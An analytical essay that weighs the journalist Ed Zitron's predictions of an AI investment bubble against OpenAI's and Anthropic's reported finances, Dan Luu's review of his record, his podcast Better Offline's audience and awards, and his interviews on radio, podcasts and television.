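Zitron did give a deadline for OpenAI, which he said was "going to run out of money in the next year". That year ends in January 2027, but the prediction looks very likely to fail, based on figures Zitron has since gathered. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. The company then received $35 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from SoftBank and $11 billion in a new funding round. To run out by the end of January, it would have to use up about $149 billion in ten months.

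An episode in an earlier series, *The Case Against Generative AI*, accused Nvidia of funding "neoclouds", indebted companies that rent out AI computing power, so that they could buy more of its chips. The accusation appears in Anghami's listing for *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. If a supplier pays for its customers' purchases, its sales can make demand look stronger than it is.

Zitron makes the same complaint about cloud companies. Amazon's April 2026 deal included $5 billion of investment in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion with Amazon. In *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, Zitron says that companies would not do this if demand were real. That goes too far, because Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Morningstar,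 and an investment from Amazon doesn't count as revenue. Still, these deals mean that problems at Anthropic would quickly hurt its suppliers.

In his monologue on the November 2026 midterm elections, Zitron added a political reason the spending might stop. Voters who reject data centers could slow construction even if investors would still pay for it.

### What Anthropic's third quarter shows

The newest figures offer some support to both sides. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the Anthropic filing. It had an operating loss of $567 million, spending about $1.03 for every dollar it earned, compared with about $2.75 in 2025 as a whole. It had made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. In October 2025 Zitron had found no evidence of a path to profit without price rises that customers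 would refuse to pay, but less than a year later Anthropic was very close to covering its costs.

The same filing also supports Zitron's warning. Growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, those commitments would come to about $90 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be only $68 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them.

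The September draft listed $518 billion in commitments, and Dina reports that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 per cent of that sum, or would have to pay it whether or not it used the computing power. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, which would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

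In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron (2026) bases his best current defence on this mismatch. He says Anthropic timed its share sale for when it would look its best, before the largest bills arrived. He also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found no financial payoff from AI for large American companies outside technology, where profit margins and revenue per worker had stayed flat. If customers can't see a return, they may well cut back. But Slok's averages cover hundreds of companies and could hide gains at the minority that use AI heavily.

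### Dan Luu's review of the predictions

Luu's review covers many more of Zitron's predictions, but it draws mainly on newsletter posts and talks and does not score the show's episodes. Luu started it after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record and worrying that its author had picked the worst examples. To get a fairer sample, Luu asked ChatGPT to list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the linked posts, and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were bound to come true.

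One of Zitron's clearest mistakes was about Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant. He said the forecast was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired for it, but Gemini went on to reach 750 million users.

Zitron had also written that Cursor, an AI coding company, had no realistic buyer, but Luu reports that it later sold for $60 billion. In the October 2025 exclusive, Zitron presented Cursor as a victim of what he calls the "subprime AI crisis", in which AI developers attract customers with low prices and then raise them. Cursor's Amazon bill doubled in June 2025, just after Anthropic, its main supplier, introduced new charges. Zitron suspected a connection, though he admitted he couldn't prove it, and expected other AI startups to suffer in the same way.

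In a November 2024 talk, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22 per cent in 2025, Google's 15 per cent and Microsoft's 17 per cent. This growth counts against what Zitron said about the companies, but less against the rot economy, his theory that companies make products worse in order to grow. Luu, who worked at Google in 2013, supports part of that theory. A search engineer there predicted that Google would make advertisements look more like search results in steps too small for objectors to stop, because each step made money. Luu says this happened, but thinks it would have happened whoever ran search, which undercuts the show's claim that Prabhakar Raghavan destroyed Google's search.

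Luu also passes on a correction by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Zitron had used a spreadsheet to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, which made him suspicious of the company's published figures. Lee found that the spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated two autumn months as one, and skipped the end of October. Another reader noticed that it included a 30 February. Zitron's estimates put one autumn month's revenue at more than $400 million. Anthropic later reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for the year in a filing, so the gap that Zitron found suspicious came largely from the spreadsheet's date errors.

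Luu expects the review to contain multiple errors, found it hard to stay careful while reading so much bad reasoning, and thinks a team of independent scorers would do better. After publication, Luu corrected an entry on a prediction that seemed to be about GPT-5 but was probably about GPT-4.5. Because the list of predictions came from ChatGPT and is not a random sample, it can't be used to reliably estimate the percentage that failed. But the individual failures are easy to check, and Zitron made several of the failed predictions with great confidence.

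Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise more. The Reddit post unfairly counted this as a failed prediction because OpenAI had not collapsed within two years. Luu left it out because it could hardly have been wrong.

### Zitron's answer

In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says critics dislike his emotion and his unusual route into journalism, and that his thorough work frustrates people who are less thorough. He doesn't address Gemini or the spreadsheet there. He gives a better answer elsewhere, saying that putting dates on predictions isn't very useful and that he would rather describe what the end of the bubble would look like. This approach is reasonable, since people can see that prices are too high without knowing when they will fall, but it also makes him harder to prove wrong.

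In *Running Dry*, published on 3 November 2026, Zitron names two signs to watch for: data center debt becoming very hard to raise, and AI startups no longer being able to count on venture capital. There was some evidence of strain that autumn. *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (Scherer, 2026) describes several weeks of falling prices for AI-linked stocks and bonds. OpenAI sought $30 billion in its latest funding round and raised $11 billion, which Zitron took to mean that the big investors had put in all they were willing to. Yet those who took part paid almost 50% more for a stake in the company than in March, as its valuation had risen from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion.

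## How large is the audience, and how have the show's arguments spread?

It is unclear how many people listen to Better Offline. iHeartMedia would not give a figure when Tabby Kinder profiled Zitron for the Financial Times in September 2025, according to a passage quoted in *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back* (Roush, 2025). The spread of the show's arguments is easier to trace. Zitron has taken them to public radio, a foreign policy think tank and business television.

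### Substitutes for a listener count

iHeartMedia does say that it reaches nine out of ten Americans every month. But that is the reach of the whole company, including its radio stations, so someone who hears a song on one of them in the car counts towards it.

The newsletter had more than 75,000 subscribers by September 2025, Kinder reported, up from more than 50,000 that February. Interest in Zitron's work was growing fast, but the subscriber count doesn't show how many people listen to the podcast either, because the two audiences only partly overlap.

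In a listing that runs to 6 November 2026, Pod Engine shows Better Offline with an average of 4.6 out of 5 from 668 ratings on Apple Podcasts in the United States, and 4.4 from 1,799 on Spotify. Most listeners never rate a podcast, so audiences of very different sizes could produce these totals. Apple also counts ratings separately for each country. When the show had 34 episodes, its Australian page on Apple Podcasts had 20 ratings. The averages probably overstate how much listeners like the show, because fans are more likely to rate it, and in March 2024 Zitron asked his newsletter subscribers for five-star ratings.

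Pod Engine also lists 1.19 billion YouTube views for the show as of September 2025. That would average about 4 million views for each of its 290 episodes, which is implausible for a podcast with so few ratings. The figure may include views of other programmes on the same channel.

Chart positions have a different weakness because podcast apps rank shows against each other and give a lot of weight to recent activity. A new show with a burst of followers can pass an older one with many more regular listeners.

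There is even less evidence about who the listeners are. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the journalist Eric Newcomer told Zitron that his followers looked like "a bunch of anonymous accounts". Zitron answered that they included janitors, line cooks, teachers, academics and many technology workers. He may be right, but a host mostly hears from the keenest listeners. The Reddit forum and Discord chat server that Zitron links to in the episode notes also mostly attract the keenest listeners.

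### Awards and reviews

The show won its main prize for *The Man That Destroyed Google Search*, an episode in which Zitron accused Prabhakar Raghavan of putting Google's advertising profits ahead of useful results. In April 2025 Zitron used the notes to an episode of Better Offline to ask listeners to vote for it in the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet. He called it "Man Who Killed Google Search", the title his newsletter had used.

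iHeartMedia (2025) announced that Better Offline had won the Webby for Best Business Individual Episode, the category in which Zitron had been campaigning. The announcement doesn't name the episode. Members of the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences choose the Webby winner in each category, while the public votes for a separate People's Voice winner. Better Offline did not win the public vote, since the announcement names all eight of the company's People's Voice winners and the show is not among them. The company's totals match those that the Webby Awards (2025) published on 22 April.

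Six weeks earlier, Better Offline had lost the best technology podcast award at its own publisher's ceremony. iHeartRadio's *iHeartPodcast Awards* (2025) lists it as one of five nominees for the award, which went to Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Zitron later said on Newcomer's podcast that both journalists talk down to people who dislike AI.

Magazine critics had noticed the show in its first year. Esquire included it in its list of the best podcasts of 2024, which Year-End Lists reproduces in *The 26 Best Podcasts of 2024* (2024). In December 2024, Nicholas Quah of Vulture called the show "a fresh shot in the arm" and compared it to an alternative weekly newspaper because it treats the technology industry as an elite with few merits. Great Pods' *Better Offline*, a page of critics' reviews, includes Quah's praise and a three-out-of-five rating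 from The Podcast Geek. All of this coverage appeared before Zitron published the leaked figures on AI companies' finances in late 2025.

### On the Media

In January 2025 Zitron appeared on On the Media, a public radio programme about journalism. Its host, Brooke Gladstone, asked why DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had frightened investors so badly that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. In *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, he said that DeepSeek had trained a model to compete with OpenAI's for about $5.5 million, using 2,048 chips, while the American giants had hundreds of thousands. He called the cheap model "potentially apocalyptic for OpenAI" and argued that American developers had never needed to be efficient, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept giving them money.

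Gladstone asked whether anyone could trust DeepSeek's numbers. Zitron replied that nobody had to, since the company had published the model and its methods and people were already running it. That was a good answer about the model's performance and running costs, but running a finished model doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on training it.

She also said she had thought AI was getting much better at catching false answers, but Zitron said it had improved only slightly. He then dismissed AI agents, systems meant to carry out tasks for a user, saying that language models "don't do things". OpenAI's first agent was new and unreliable, so he had reason to complain about the product. But he was wrong about what language models could do, since agents now write software and do mathematical research. OpenAI also survived DeepSeek comfortably and more than tripled its revenue that year.

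### The Carnegie Endowment's podcast

Jon Bateman pressed harder on whether AI is useful. He hosts The World Unpacked, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the two agreed that AI companies were spending extraordinary sums, but Bateman objected that he got "tremendous value" out of ChatGPT. For example, he had recently married and needed to know whether to file taxes jointly or separately. ChatGPT ran the calculations using the couple's figures, and he could roughly check the results.

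Zitron called this "search two", the product Google might have built if it had not made search worse to sell advertising. Bateman answered that a search result would not include his and his wife's incomes or their student loans. Zitron then warned that mistakes can be dangerous. A friend of his who works in nuclear safety had asked an early ChatGPT how to put out certain chemical fires, and some of the answers would have caused explosions. Zitron said a reader can at least see who wrote a web page, such as an accountant or the Mayo Clinic. Bateman pointed out that doctors also make mistakes and that ChatGPT can supply citations to check.

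Bateman made the better argument here, because working out one couple's tax takes more than finding a page about tax. Zitron's stronger reply was that none of it justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and a useful product can indeed lose money on every customer.

Bateman asked whether OpenAI could close the gap with advertising. Zitron said OpenAI would need years to build what Google has, and cited Perplexity, an AI search company that earned $20,000 from ads in 2024. Perplexity's ad revenue is weak evidence about OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users who could see ads.

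Bateman was more worried than Zitron about the consequences of a crash. He estimated that the seven largest technology companies made up 35 to 40 per cent of the US stock market, and feared that a steep fall in their shares could spread to the banks and cause a recession. Zitron expected ordinary investors to lose a lot of money, but doubted that a crash would be as bad as 2008, when bad mortgages had spread through banks and insurers. He also said he had never claimed that Google or Microsoft would go out of business.

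### Newcomer's podcast

Newcomer's second interview with Zitron was released on 8 June 2026. Newcomer writes a newsletter about startups and runs an AI conference, but he has argued that OpenAI was overvalued. His main objection to Zitron's argument was that companies do find value in AI. His own company had used it to build a ticketing system instead of buying one.

Zitron asked Newcomer whether he had paid by the token, the small chunk of text AI companies bill by. Newcomer doubted it. Zitron said this made him "the victim of a con", because he had judged the product at a price that could not last. By Zitron's figures, a subscriber could use $8 to $13.50 worth of tokens for every dollar of the subscription. He said Uber had used up its annual token budget in four months and then limited its engineers to $1,500 a month each.

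Newcomer replied that customers who complain about a price rise must want the product. He also thought that Zitron had learned the wrong lesson from Uber. Newcomer had covered its years of heavy losses and watched critics build elaborate models from a few leaked numbers. Uber then raised its prices, kept its riders and made a profit. Zitron said the scale was completely different, because Uber had burned about $32 billion in its whole history, while Anthropic had raised more than $75 billion in six months. He added that programmers, unlike taxi passengers, can't know the price in advance because they can't tell how many tokens a job will take, and that they pay even if the AI gets it wrong.

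The unpredictable bills are a real problem for customers. The size of the subsidy is less certain, because Zitron valued tokens at the prices AI companies charge, which may be well above what the tokens cost to produce. Anthropic's later accounts show that its revenue covered nearly all its spending in the third quarter of 2026, which is evidence against the idea that its customers as a whole pay a small fraction of the true cost.

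Zitron said the profit Anthropic expected in the second quarter depended on a discount that Elon Musk's SpaceX had given it on computing in May and June. Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter and a small loss in the next one. That would fit his explanation, though a rise in other costs could also have caused the loss.

Newcomer then asked what Zitron had got wrong since 2024. "I definitely flubbed how quickly it would end," Zitron said, adding that he had once predicted the boom would last three more quarters. He said that in early 2025 he had stopped trying to predict the peak, but moments later he predicted that it would come with the AI companies' share sales.

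Asked what would change his mind, Zitron said AI companies would have to eliminate false answers completely, which he considers impossible. Newcomer objected that people make mistakes too. Zitron replied that people learn from theirs, and that companies promising to replace half of all white-collar workers had set the standard themselves. That standard is a fair way to judge the companies' advertising but a poor test of whether AI is worth paying for, because businesses pay fallible people all the time. It also means that no realistic improvement could count against his view.

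### Television and the press

By 2026 Zitron was also appearing on television. In June the American news channel MS NOW interviewed him about a possible collapse of the AI boom. On CNBC in August he repeated his complaint that Nvidia funds its own customers, applying it to a new scheme to finance AI. In October he discussed Muse, an AI agent from Meta, on BBC News. Newcomer, who used to work at Bloomberg, had also watched him on Bloomberg and was disappointed by the hosts' defence of AI, which Newcomer described as essentially that smart people believed in it.

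The exclusives spread partly because Zitron repeated them himself. Nine days after he published OpenAI's bills from Microsoft, Carnegie released the interview in which Zitron told Bateman that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on inference since the start of 2024. Bateman did not challenge the number. The Decoder, an AI news site, covered the same leak more cautiously, writing in its headline that the finances "hint" that inference "may be" consuming OpenAI's revenue.

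### How much of this is due to the show?

Much of the attention went to Zitron's writing. In a profile, Kinder introduces him through a 13,000-word newsletter essay that calls Microsoft's chief executive "either a liar or a specific kind of idiot". Gladstone mentioned both the show and the newsletter, but told him "I've been reading you" and quoted from an essay. The Google story that caused an outcry was a newsletter article. Zitron released the financial exclusives in both the newsletter and the podcast, but a journalist checking a monthly bill will find it more easily in an article than in a recording.

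The prizes, reviews and conversations with guests do belong to the show. The show may also have brought the argument to many people who would never read 13,000 words about it, but without listener numbers nobody can say how many.

Others had reached similar conclusions independently. Zitron told Bateman that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was "very early" in arguing that larger language models would bring diminishing returns. Zitron became much more alarmed about the money in July 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. On the program On the Media, he borrowed a point from Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who had rejected comparing AI to the smartphone because the phone industry had planned its path years ahead. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had warned of a bubble in data centers. By November 2025, Bateman said,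 mainstream economists and even some heads of AI companies could no longer avoid the question.
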